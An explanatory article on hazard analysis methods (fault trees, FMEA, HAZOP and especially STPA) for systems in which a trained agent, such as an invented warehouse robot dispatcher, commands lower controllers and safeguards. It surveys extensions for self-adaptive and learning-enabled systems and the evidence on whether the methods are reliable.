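# Hazard analysis of systems in which learned agents control lower layers

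## What is hazard analysis, and what changes with a learned controller?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering concerned with working out, before an accident, how a system could do harm and what must be true to prevent it. Engineers developed it for missiles, chemical plants and aircraft, whose controllers were either people following procedures or devices and programs that someone had designed and could explain. Some newer systems place above such controllers a learned agent, which is a trained model that chooses commands for other controllers or tools. It may schedule robots, set targets for a plant's controllers, or fly an aircraft through its autopilot. Its lower layers are the controllers, safeguards and tools that receive its commands and act on the process being controlled.

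Hazard analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that those responsible for a system will not accept. Death and injury usually come first, but Leveson and Thomas's (2018) engineering handbook also includes property damage, pollution, mission failure and leaks of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, deaths may depend on a release of radioactive material, the wind and the distance to the nearest town. Engineers cannot control the wind and may not control where the town is, so the hazard is the release. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Flight can end in a crash, but "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, because nobody wants to prevent flight.

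A safety constraint is a condition that must hold to prevent a hazard, and the analyst usually writes it by stating the opposite of the hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation, the constraint is that they must maintain it. Other constraints state what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if two aircraft do come too close, something must detect it and act to prevent a collision. These constraints don't specify a device, and Leveson and Thomas advise against writing "install a collision avoidance system" at this stage because the analyst may then overlook better solutions.

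### The older methods

Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backward from a harm to its causes. H. A. Watson devised it at Bell Laboratories in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains how to do it. The analyst picks one undesired event, the top event, and looks for its causes, then for the causes of those causes, down to basic events such as a valve that sticks. Every event either happens or does not. OR gates join causes that are each sufficient alone, and AND gates join causes that must occur together. The main product is a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Suppose a vehicle fails to stop if its main brake fails and either the spare brake or the spare's power supply fails too. The minimal cut sets are {main brake, spare brake} and {main brake,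 power supply}. If each part fails once in 1,000 uses, independently of the others, each set has a probability of one in a million and the top event about two in a million. That figure does not hold if one manufacturing defect disables both brakes, which is why NASA treats a cut set of identical parts as a warning sign. A tree also covers only the faults that its analyst judges realistic.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's parts and works forward to the effects of their failure. The US military developed it, and industries including shipping adopted it, according to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025). Under the IEC's international standard, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the analyst lists the ways each item could fail to perform its function and traces the effects, both locally and on the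 whole system. In a NASA example, two amplifiers run in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. In 90% of failures, the amplifier fails open and the other one keeps the system working. Another 5% are shorts, which bring the system down. The analyst knows too little about the remaining 5% and counts them as equally serious. Adding up the critical modes gives a system failure probability of 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the result from treating every amplifier failure as fatal. But FMEA considers one fault at a time, so the sum omits the case in which both amplifiers fail open.

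A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team exercise that dates from the 1960s, according to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026). Specialists from several disciplines divide a design into parts and state the design intent of each, which IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) defines as the behaviour that the designer desires or has specified. They then apply a fixed set of guide words to each intent to identify possible deviations. For a pipe that should carry ten litres of coolant a minute, NO means no flow, MORE and LESS mean too much and too little, REVERSE means the coolant flows backward, and OTHER THAN means the pipe contains a different fluid. Other guide words cover timing and order. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation that seems credible. The method presupposes that someone can state what each part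 should do, and IEC requires an accurate and complete representation of the design before the study starts.

Leveson and Thomas argue that all three methods depend on breaking a system into parts, or its behaviour into chains of events, and then combining the results. That works if components operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do in the whole, and do not affect one another through feedback loops. Attaching probabilities also requires failures to occur at random, whereas a flawed program goes wrong every time the triggering conditions arise. HAZOP escapes part of the criticism because it starts from deviations rather than failures, but those deviations can only be defined relative to an intended behaviour. Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumptions are close enough to true for the electromechanical equipment these methods were built to handle.

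### Accidents in which nothing fails

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed spacecraft, in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs signalled a landing, but those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during descent. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it. The programmers had started the landing routine early to even out the load on the processor, so the routine was already running when the false signal arrived. The engines cut out 40 metres above the surface, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the legs deployed as planned, the sensors picked up a vibration within their design specification, and the computer shut down the engines as specified.

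An analyst could have included "software cuts engines early" in a fault tree, because NASA's handbook allows software errors and human errors as basic events. But the analyst would have had to think of that event first, and would not have found it by listing the ways the legs, sensors and computer can break.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats safety as a control problem. Losses occur when the controllers in a system, whether people, software or organisations, do not enforce the safety constraints. Component failure is still one reason this happens. Thomas borrows four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. This process model is what the controller takes to be true of the process. The lander's process model represented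 the craft as on the ground while it was still in the air.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on this model. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. This claim should be treated with some caution, because they developed and teach the method and cite workshop presentations as evidence. Sources disagree about the cost. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine-learning parts, calls it labour-intensive, dependent on experts and unsuitable for rapid development. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google that suggests otherwise. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and an analysis done up front would probably have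 prevented at least four major incidents.

### The four steps, with one command

The running example is an invented warehouse where robots carry goods between storage aisles and packing stations. People work at the stations and sometimes walk into an aisle to pick up a fallen box or free a jammed robot. A learned dispatcher, trained to ship as many orders as possible, gives each robot a route and a speed. On each robot, a conventional motion controller written by engineers turns these into currents for the wheel motors. Each robot also has a protective stop. A scanner covers a zone of floor ahead of the robot, and when something enters that zone, a separate circuit cuts the drive power and applies the brakes, whatever the dispatcher or motion controller commands. The analysis follows the command "proceed at speed v".

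In **step 1**, the analyst and the warehouse's owners define the purpose of the analysis by agreeing on two losses to prevent: injury or death of a person (L-1) and damage to robots, racking or goods (L-2). Three hazards lead to these losses.

- H-1: a robot comes closer to a person than the minimum distance for its speed (L-1).
- H-2: a robot comes too close to racking or to another robot (L-1, L-2).
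- H-3: a stationary robot blocks an escape route during an alarm (L-1).

Inverting H-1 gives the safety constraint that robots must keep the minimum distance from people that their speed requires. None of the three refers to a scanner, a motor or a dispatcher. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because a hazard that refers to a component draws analysts' attention to that component and away from the others.

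**Step 2 is to draw the control structure**, a diagram of controllers, commands, feedback and controlled processes, with authority running from top to bottom. Warehouse staff are at the top. They give the dispatcher its orders and tell it which aisles are closed. The dispatcher sends "proceed at speed v" down to the motion controllers, which drive the wheels. The protective stop sits beside the motion controller and acts on the same drive. The feedback going up consists of position, speed, load, and whether a protective stop has tripped. An arrow means only that a controller can send a command or a signal. The analyst does not assume that the layer below will carry out the command or that the signal will be accurate. Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw. For example, if no upward arrow carries people's positions to the dispatcher, it has to choose v without information about who is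 in the aisle.

**Step 3 is to find the unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is given, withheld, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time.

| Type | "Proceed at speed v" in the warehouse | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The dispatcher does not send the command to a robot that stands in an escape route during an alarm | H-3 |
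| Given | The dispatcher sends the command for an aisle where a person is working, with v too high for the robot to keep its distance | H-1 |
| Mistimed or out of order | The dispatcher sends the command before the robot ahead has cleared the junction | H-2 |
| Lasts too long or too short | The dispatcher leaves v in force after the robot has turned off the main lane toward a packing station | H-1 |

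Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete. Intuitively, a command is either missing or present, and a command that is present can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. Because v is a number, the analyst also has to check values that are too high and too low. Whether the command in each entry is unsafe depends mostly on the context. Two metres a second is harmless in an empty lane, and designers would have left out any command that was unsafe in every context.

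The protective stop does not remove any of the entries, because STPA is a worst-case method and a safeguard may not work as intended or may not suit the situation. Each entry yields a constraint on the dispatcher, such as not commanding more than a certain speed in an aisle where a person is working.

**Step 4** is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe command would not be carried out. The table's case of excessive speed near a person could have several causes. A hardware fault in the dispatcher's server may corrupt the number. Staff may have marked the aisle as clear. The dispatcher's process model may show the aisle as empty because a door sensor missed the person or its message came late. The analyst must then explain how the sensor could miss someone. Or the process model may be right, but the control algorithm, the rule that turns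 the model into a command, still produces too high a speed.

Other scenarios start from a safe command. The dispatcher orders a speed of half a metre per second, but the network delays the message and the robot keeps its old speed. Or the message arrives, but the wheels slip on a wet floor.

### What a learned dispatcher changes

If engineers had written the dispatcher by hand, the analyst could find the rule in the program that sets v. The rule might set v to two metres a second unless the door sensor reports a person. The analyst could then see that the robots would not slow down for a person who was already inside when the sensor restarted, and could see what to change. A trained dispatcher has no such rule to inspect, because its control algorithm is a large set of numbers that training adjusted until orders moved quickly. The robots may slow down near people almost every time, even though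 no explicit rule requires it. The first three steps of STPA still work, since they depend on what the dispatcher can command and on what happens in the warehouse. The difficulty arises in step 4, where the analyst has to examine the control algorithm, but engineers have begun to extend STPA to systems with learned parts.

The older methods run into the same problem sooner. A dispatcher that sends a robot past a worker at two metres a second has not broken down, so an FMEA has no failure mode to record. A HAZOP team can write a design intent for the warehouse but not for the dispatcher's choice of v in each situation, because no designer specified it. In a fault tree, "dispatcher commands excessive speed" can be a basic event, but its probability depends on who is in which aisle and what the other robots are doing, whereas the calculation assumes independent random failures.

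However, the dispatcher controls the wheels only indirectly. Every command passes through a motion controller with documentation and source code, and past a protective stop whose rule fits in one sentence. People designed those layers and can inspect and test them, so some safety constraints may hold whatever value of v these layers receive. How many hold depends on the hazard. A protective stop can act against H-1 by halting a robot, but it does not help with H-3, where the danger is a robot that stands still.

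The dispatcher's developers may also retrain it every month on new orders and a new floor plan. STPA accounts for this kind of change, since Leveson and Thomas list a control algorithm that becomes inadequate over time among the causes of unsafe control actions. IEC calls for HAZOP studies to be reviewed at intervals in case the design intent or the hazards have changed. Retraining, though, changes which robot gets which v while leaving the intent and every box and arrow in the control structure the same. A company that repeats its hazard analysis only when a drawing changes would therefore not repeat it after retraining. Its findings about slipping wheels would still hold, but any conclusions about how the dispatcher chooses speeds would describe a model no longer in use.

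### Four kinds of authority

How much protection the lower layers can give depends on what the agent may command, and agents differ widely in this.

A scheduling agent decides who does what, where and when, as the warehouse dispatcher does when it assigns routes. Its errors mostly come from combinations of commands, such as those that send two robots into one junction or too many into one aisle. A robot that checks only its own command may detect nothing unusual.

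An agent that sets targets gives a lower controller a value to reach, such as a speed for a robot, a temperature for a plant controller, or an altitude for an autopilot. The dispatcher does this when it sends v. The lower controller determines how to reach that value, and it can reject or cap a value that is out of range, provided its designers knew the range.

Commanding actuators means directly setting the motor current, the valve opening or the angle of a control surface. If the dispatcher did this, it would bypass the motion controller and any speed or acceleration limits that controller's engineers had built in. Only a safeguard with its own access to the drive, like the protective stop, could then prevent a bad command from being carried out. Errors would also have less time to show up in the feedback before they took effect.

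An agent that reconfigures lower controllers changes how they behave from then on. It may alter a speed limit, switch a mode, resize the zone a scanner covers, or turn a controller off. Human operators have long held this kind of authority. In Leveson and Thomas's main example, the brakes of an airliner, the flight crew can arm, configure and power off the automatic brake unit. One of the unsafe control actions in their analysis is powering the unit off while its anti-skid function is needed.

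One controller can hold several kinds of authority at once. In Thomas's diagram of an airliner, the crew gives the autopilot its targets, changes its modes, and moves the flaps and landing gear without it. The analyst therefore has to classify each command separately rather than the agent as a whole. The warehouse dispatcher, as described, schedules and sets targets. If an update let it shrink the scanner zones to reduce needless stops, it would also gain authority over the one layer that acts regardless of its commands. Shrinking a zone would not itself move anything, but an injury could follow hours later, after an ordinary "proceed at speed v" command that had been safe the day before.

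## How is a learned agent placed in a model of the system?

In the warehouse's control structure, the dispatcher is a single box. That is enough for listing its commands, but it gives the analyst little help in step 4, which requires explaining how a bad command could arise. Researchers have proposed several ways to add detail. One divides the box into the jobs that a supervising controller has to do. Others add the training that produced the agent, or the layers of its neural network.

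### A manager and the system it manages

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour while running to cope with new conditions. It divides such a system into a managed system and a managing system. The managed system does the work. In the warehouse, this is the robots with their sensors, motors and motion controllers. The managing system observes the managed system and changes its configuration to meet goals that people have set, such as a number of orders per hour.

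The managing system has four components. The monitor collects data on the robots and their surroundings. The analyser compares the data with the goals and, if the system is falling short, generates possible new configurations. The planner picks one and works out how to reach it, and the executor carries out the plan. All four share a store of knowledge, which holds models of the managed system, its environment and the goals, along with working models for tasks such as predicting the effect of a change. In STPA's terms, this store is a process model that several controllers share.

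Probes carry measurements up from the managed system, and effectors carry changes down to it. Ordinary sensors and actuators sit lower, between a controller and its process. For example, a robot's scanner is a sensor, while the software that queries each robot for its position is a probe. The model can also include a higher controller that influences the manager, such as a shift supervisor who raises the hourly target.

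If a worker walks into an aisle and the monitor is slow to record it, the knowledge still shows an empty aisle. The analyser therefore includes two metres a second among the options, the planner picks it because it is the fastest, and the executor sends it. These three components have worked correctly. Modelling the four components separately lets the analyst locate the delay in the monitor and write a requirement for it, such as a maximum age for data about people. With a single box, the analyst could only write that the dispatcher's process model was wrong.

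Diemert and Weber review earlier hazard analysis methods for self-adaptive systems. These methods are based on fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, and some repeat part of the analysis while the system runs. All but one covered only hazard causes in the managed system, on the assumption that the manager would carry out its changes faithfully. One of these, for example, is used to work out whether a self-healing system can respond to a failed part before a hazard occurs, so it includes the manager only as a remedy. The methods also had no prompts specific to adaptation.

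The omission is understandable, because a dispatcher cannot hit people as a robot can. In an earlier paper, *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022), Diemert and Weber themselves advise designers that they may look for hazards where the managed system meets its environment. But the cause of a hazard can lie higher up, in the manager. A working robot with accurate sensors will still travel too fast past a worker if the manager has configured it for an empty aisle.

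A learned agent does not fit this model perfectly. The model's manager reconfigures lower controllers, whereas the dispatcher sends them targets. An analyst can work around this by treating v as one of the motion controller's settings. A dispatcher that is a single trained network is harder to fit, because it turns orders and positions directly into commands and has no separate analyser or planner to examine. Diemert and Weber accept that their method may not apply to managers with a different design. An analyst could still use the four components as a checklist for a single-network dispatcher, for example by asking what happens when its data arrive late, but this would not trace a fault inside the network.

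### Four types of adaptation

The extended method adds a step between drawing the control structure and looking for unsafe control actions. In this step, the analyst assigns every kind of change the manager can make to one of four types from the 2022 paper. The type depends on whether the change can affect a safety-critical function and, if so, on when someone shows that the change is safe.

Diemert and Weber illustrate the types with a water heater. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90°C for longer than two seconds. The manager adjusts the gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts to a temperature error.

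**Type 0** changes do not affect any safety-critical function. If an independent monitor measures the outflow and can close a valve and cut the power in time, the gains no longer affect safety. The analyst still has to check whether probes and effectors interfere with the managed system. For example, a probe might send a controller so many requests that its critical tasks run short of processor time.

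**Type I** changes can affect safety, but the manager chooses only among options that engineers have shown to be safe throughout the operating domain. For example, the heater might have ten approved sets of gains. The analyst checks whether the manager could apply an option not on the list, whether the stored list could become corrupted, and whether an effector could apply a valid option incorrectly.

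**Type II** options are also fixed in advance, but each is safe only under certain conditions. For example, one aggressive set of gains is suitable only for fast-flowing water below 2°C. Before using it, the manager has to confirm that the conditions hold and record this in the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. The analyst must also consider late or inaccurate monitoring, outdated knowledge, and options applied when their conditions do not hold. The 2022 definition required each successive change to narrow the permitted conditions, but this rule was dropped in 2023. A dispatcher could not have followed the rule, because a dispatcher has to return to a slow speed when someone enters an aisle.

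**Type III** covers options that engineers cannot list or cannot show to be safe beforehand. In the example, a neural network controls the heating and the manager changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The manager tests each candidate network in a set of simulations and installs it only if it passes, though the simulations can still miss problems. The manager also tracks the total time the water spends within 5% of the limit, and resets the controller if that time is too long. The analyst has to consider all the Type II problems, as well as late or missing resets and goals that conflict or are out of date.

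A manager's type depends on what its designers allow it to alter, not on whether it uses machine learning. The warehouse dispatcher could therefore belong to any of the four types. A learned manager that can only pick from ten approved sets of gains might choose a slow set but cannot choose a dangerous one.

| Type | What the dispatcher may alter | What the analyst has to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order in which customers' orders are packed, while a conventional traffic controller sets all routes and speeds | Whether the dispatcher's requests for data could slow down the motion controllers |
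| I | The speed v, from a list of speeds that are safe in every aisle, with or without people | Whether a speed that is not on the list could reach a robot, and whether the change of speed is itself safe |
| II | The speed v, including two metres a second in aisles without people | Whether the dispatcher could receive news of a person too late |
| III | Acceleration limits and scanner zones, with new values for each robot during the shift | Whether the automatic check could pass a bad value, and whether robots return to standard settings in time |

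The dispatcher in the running example is Type II, since the safety of v depends on who is in the aisle. Its owners could make it Type I by capping v at a speed that is safe next to people everywhere, but they would ship fewer orders. Even then, a list of safe speeds would not be enough, because two robots travelling at approved speeds can still meet at a junction. A scheduling agent's option is the assignment for the whole fleet. With 20 robots and five speeds, there are about 95 trillion combinations of speeds alone. Engineers could not examine each one, so they would need a rule that covers them all, such as a lock that admits one robot to a junction at a time.

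The protective stop can make the dispatcher's commands Type 0, as the independent monitor does for the heater, but this depends on the hazard. For H-1, a robot too close to a person, the commands are Type 0 only if the stop is effective at every speed the dispatcher can command and the dispatcher cannot resize the scanner zone. The stop does not make them Type 0 for H-3, the blocked escape route. Analysts should therefore classify each command separately for each hazard, which is a finer division than Diemert and Weber make.

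### Three systems analysed with the extended method

Diemert and Weber applied their method to the water heater and to two systems that self-adaptation researchers often use as examples. The two systems are DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network that reports incidents to security staff, and UNDERSEA, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that collects measurements.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
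|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Sensor network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In several of the scenarios, no part of the manager is broken. In one sensor network scenario, interference stops some of the nodes from transmitting. The analyser offers new configurations, but the goals conflict and no configuration meets them all, so the planner chooses none. The network stays as it is and an incident goes unreported. In one underwater vehicle scenario, a sensor slows down and a probe reports this correctly. But the manager's model of how accuracy depends on speed is wrong, so the manager speeds the vehicle up and the measurements get worse.

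These cases show that the method can be used on quite different systems, and the scenarios are believable. The scenario counts are less informative, because an analyst who spent longer would have produced more. The number of possible scenarios grows combinatorially, so the authors wrote only one or two for each unsafe control action. They also did not compare the method with ordinary STPA. Some of the 60 scenarios for the underwater vehicle would probably have turned up without the four components and the adaptation types, but without that comparison we don't know how many.

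### Training as part of the control structure

The model of manager and managed system starts with an agent that already exists, so it leaves out training. If a mistake during training makes the dispatcher send robots too fast past workers, the analyst can see the unsafe speed in the diagram but not the mistake. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed how researchers had applied STPA to systems with learned parts. Of the 144 papers they found, 31 combined the two subjects. Only two of the 31 modelled development as well as operation, and both dealt with the safety and security of autonomous vehicles. None of the 31 modelled anything smaller than a whole component.

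The DeepSTPA method adds the learned model's life cycle to the control structure, including data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. It treats developers as controllers and their decisions as control actions. Within the same structure, the analyst also draws the network's internal layers as separate elements that pass data to one another.

Qi and colleagues demonstrate it on an automatic emergency braking system for a car. The system learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. Designing the reward and the simulated traffic therefore replaces data preparation. The network estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and the system normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

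Ordinary STPA would already find the relevant unsafe control action, which is that the component does not give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA looks for the causes. In development, it identifies badly chosen training settings and an incomplete reward function, such as one that omits a secondary goal. Inside the network, it identifies a layer that loses detail because it scans its input through too large a window or in steps that are too big. It also identifies a gap between the reward that the network estimates for an action and the reward that the action would really bring. It lists four possible reasons for this gap: the network copes poorly with new situations, it explored too little or too much in training, it needs more examples than it received, or rewards were too rare for it to learn from. The remedies include more varied training data and extra rewards along the way.

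The entries for the layers are less convincing than those for development. An oversized window is a fixed property of the design, not a command given at the wrong moment, so in STPA's own terms it belongs among the causes in step 4. Counting it as an unsafe control action lengthens the list without making it clearer. Qi and colleagues also do not show that such a window makes a car brake late. Their remedies are ordinary good practice in reinforcement learning, and a developer could adopt them all and still not know whether the car will stop.

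Modelling development is more useful, because people make its decisions and others can check them. Suppose the warehouse dispatcher's developers reward it for every shipped order and penalise it for every collision. Nothing in that reward discourages the dispatcher from leaving a robot in front of an emergency exit. Before any training, an analyst who compares the reward function with the list of hazards would notice that H-3 is missing from the reward.

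Including the developers in the diagram also brings monthly retraining into the analysis. "Install a retrained dispatcher" becomes a control action, which can be unsafe in the usual four ways. The developers may fail to retrain the dispatcher after the floor plan changes, or install a model trained on faulty records. They may install it before the evaluation is complete, or keep using it after the conditions in its training data have changed. Such an analysis would show the company that retraining requires another review.

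To show that DeepSTPA is better than STPA, Qi and colleagues compared their results with another team's published analysis of emergency braking. Using judgement rather than measurement, they rated STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but rated DeepSTPA as slower, costlier and more complex. DeepSTPA was almost certain to be rated more comprehensive, because its diagram contains more control actions and so yields more unsafe ones.

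### A HAZOP for learned systems

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), a group led by the same first author, had already tried a similar extension of HAZOP in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They divide a system into three levels and run a HAZOP on each. From top to bottom, the levels are the whole system, the life cycle of the learned model, and the inside of the network. They treat each layer of a small network (up to five layers) as a separate part, and group the layers of a larger network into blocks.

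The example is an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer into it. A neural network recognises objects in camera images, and the vehicle uses the result to plan its path. At the system level, combining the guide word NO with the action that should follow from camera data gives "no action", which leaves the vehicle drifting with the current. One possible cause is that the camera has stopped sending images, and one mitigation is a second guidance system that uses sound. At the life-cycle level, "wrong label" means someone labelled the training images incorrectly, so the network recognises objects less accurately. Inside the network, "wrong extracting" means the layers pick out the wrong features of the image.

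The paper calls deviations in the two lower levels latent hazards, because a mislabelled image cannot hurt anyone until the vehicle acts on what the network learned from it. It also redefines the guide words MORE and LESS to refer to amounts of data instead of liquid, and adds new ones, including INVALID, INCOMPLETE and PERTURBED, for data that an attacker has altered.

The design intent that a HAZOP needs is easy to state for labelling, since a picture of a dock should be labelled "dock", but much harder to state for a layer inside a network. Training determined which features the layer picks out, and no designer wrote down the right ones, so the team can judge an extraction wrong only by seeing that the final output was wrong. At the lowest level, the team therefore finds reasonable suspicions, such as an unsuitable setting, more than deviations in HAZOP's sense. Qi and colleagues assume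 that problems are easier to fix at the higher levels, and they allow a team to stop before the lowest level if it has already found and mitigated every hazard.

Linking the levels is also difficult. The paper suggests looking for matching guide words, so that "no localisation" at one level would prompt the team to check for a connection with "no action" at another. But it acknowledges that choosing guide words is subjective, and that the team could miss a link if two experts describe the same problem in different words. The paper also sketches a Bayesian network, a diagram that attaches probabilities to causal links. These probabilities are only illustrative, and real ones would have to come largely from expert judgement.

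### Do these methods find more hazards, and do analysts agree?

The best controlled evidence concerns ordinary STPA. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, applying each technique to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system). The researchers counted and categorized the software safety requirements in each group's report.

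| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of the categories covered | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took about 23% longer, so it produced only slightly more requirements per minute. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions. These results are hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA costs much less than the older methods, although the students in the study were beginners.

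The experiment does not show that STPA finds more of the actual hazards. The total includes only what the students reported, and there was no independent list of what they should have found. The shares in the first row add up to exactly 1, so either no two methods led to the same requirement or, more likely, the count includes duplicates. The comparison also uses only nine group reports, one for each combination of method and system, so it cannot show whether two groups using STPA on the same system would have agreed.

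In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas mention some comparisons in which the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. These comparisons are a stronger test than the student experiment, because the accident provides an independent check on the results. Leveson and Thomas also claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, but not all studies support this. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* concludes that STPA and FMEA focus on distinct aspects of risk and can identify different causes. If so, a team that switches entirely to STPA could miss causes that FMEA would have found.

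There is less evidence on whether analysts agree with each other, and it is not encouraging. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested three systems-based methods, including STPA. They found weak to moderate stability and accuracy in predicting risks, with no statistically significant differences between the methods. If the same people get different results when they repeat an analysis, different people are unlikely to agree. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA study of a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam in real time, describes its list of priority scenarios as subjective. The team chose the scenarios partly for their relation to one department's recent experience, so other departments could not adopt the list.

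The extensions for adaptive and learned systems give analysts more prompts, which may be useful. Diemert and Weber found that their modelling steps helped them organise their thinking and recheck details, but they did not test repeatability and could not rule out widely different results. Their classification step could widen the differences. One analyst might put the dispatcher's choice of speed under Type 0 because they trust the protective stop, while another puts it under Type II. Only the second would investigate delayed information about a person in the aisle.

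STPA's developers have been working on the same weakness. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that identifying unsafe control actions works well but writing scenarios "feels ad-hoc". He proposes a formal structure for scenarios and reports that it increases repeatability and frequently catches flaws that analysts had missed. MIT PSAS's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* claims that the results depend less on who does the analysis. Both claims come from STPA's proponents. In March 2025, the engineering body SAE published a standard, J3307, that defines what an analysis must contain to count as STPA. MIT PSAS's *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit against J3307 that supported a government decision. Such a standard can expose skipped steps, but two compliant analyses can still contain different scenarios.

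A better test would use systems with a record of real incidents. MIT PSAS's *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (2025) describes a plan for such a test with aviation authorities from several countries. Specialists from the regulators learn STPA and apply it to systems already approved in the usual way. Another team separately collects data on what went wrong with those systems in service, and the specialists compare STPA's results with both the standard analysis and the actual events. For learned agents, Diemert and Weber suggest a trial in which one group uses ordinary STPA and another uses their extension, but they left it for others to run. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends a smaller test for AI companies that have no structured method, in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat and compare their findings with the company's existing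 list of risks. That would show whether STPA adds anything to the list, but with so few analysts it could not show whether others would find the same hazards.

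## Why does hazard analysis fail when nobody designed the controller?

Each step of STPA relies on information that engineers normally have about a controller they built. Training can produce a working controller without producing that information. Some steps work almost as well without it, but others fail.

### What each step needs

For Step 1, which names the losses and hazards, the analyst needs to know only the system's purpose and surroundings. The warehouse's three hazards would be the same whether a person, a program or a network chose the speeds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that this holds only for systems with a specific job. With a general-purpose model, the analyst would have to consider every function anyone might ask of it in every setting.

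Step 2 needs boundaries between parts. A self-driving car with a modular design has separate software for finding its location, recognising objects and planning a path. An end-to-end design replaces these modules with a single learned one (*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, 2026). *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that this is becoming a dominant commercial strategy. A correct control structure diagram for an end-to-end car has one box instead of several, which gives the analyst much less to examine.

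The analyst also needs to know what the controller's process model contains. Thomas (2018) says it includes the current state of the system, the ways that state can change, and the required relationships among the system's variables. The analyst can look these up in the source code of a hand-written dispatcher. A trained network may hold equivalent information, but it is spread across unlabelled weights. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, researchers have begun to match some learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but this work falls well short of what safety assurance requires.

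A 2018 crash in Arizona shows the value of a process model that people can read. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car first classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact, then as "other", then as a vehicle again. It classified her as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds and as unknown at 1.5. Because the classification kept changing, the tracking software never determined where she was going. The record points to a specific fault, a poor method of combining the sensors' results. An end-to-end car might have no intermediate classifications to record.

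Step 3 needs a list of commands and the contexts in which each is unsafe. In an example from Thomas (2025), a computer sends the shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving. The warehouse dispatcher causes no difficulty because it has few commands and its designers chose them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) likewise applies the usual four types of unsafe control action to a neural network controller. But if an agent can write database queries or messages to staff, its list of commands is open-ended. The analyst can group these commands under a heading such as "sends an instruction to staff", but still has to work out which instructions would be dangerous.

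Step 4 requires analysts to explain why a controller might act unsafely. Thomas (2020) gives two patterns for a loss scenario: "Controller incorrectly believes X because …" and "Controller control algorithm does not enforce Y because …". Engineers use the reason after "because" to decide what to repair, but for a learned controller they may find only a correlation. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Discovering this was useful, but it could not show whether the system also relied on other accidental cues.

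The analysis should produce requirements, for which Thomas gives patterns such as "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E". A programmer can add that condition to a program, but nobody can write it into a network's weights. According to the National Academies, a learned component's specification is its training examples, and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs get similar responses.

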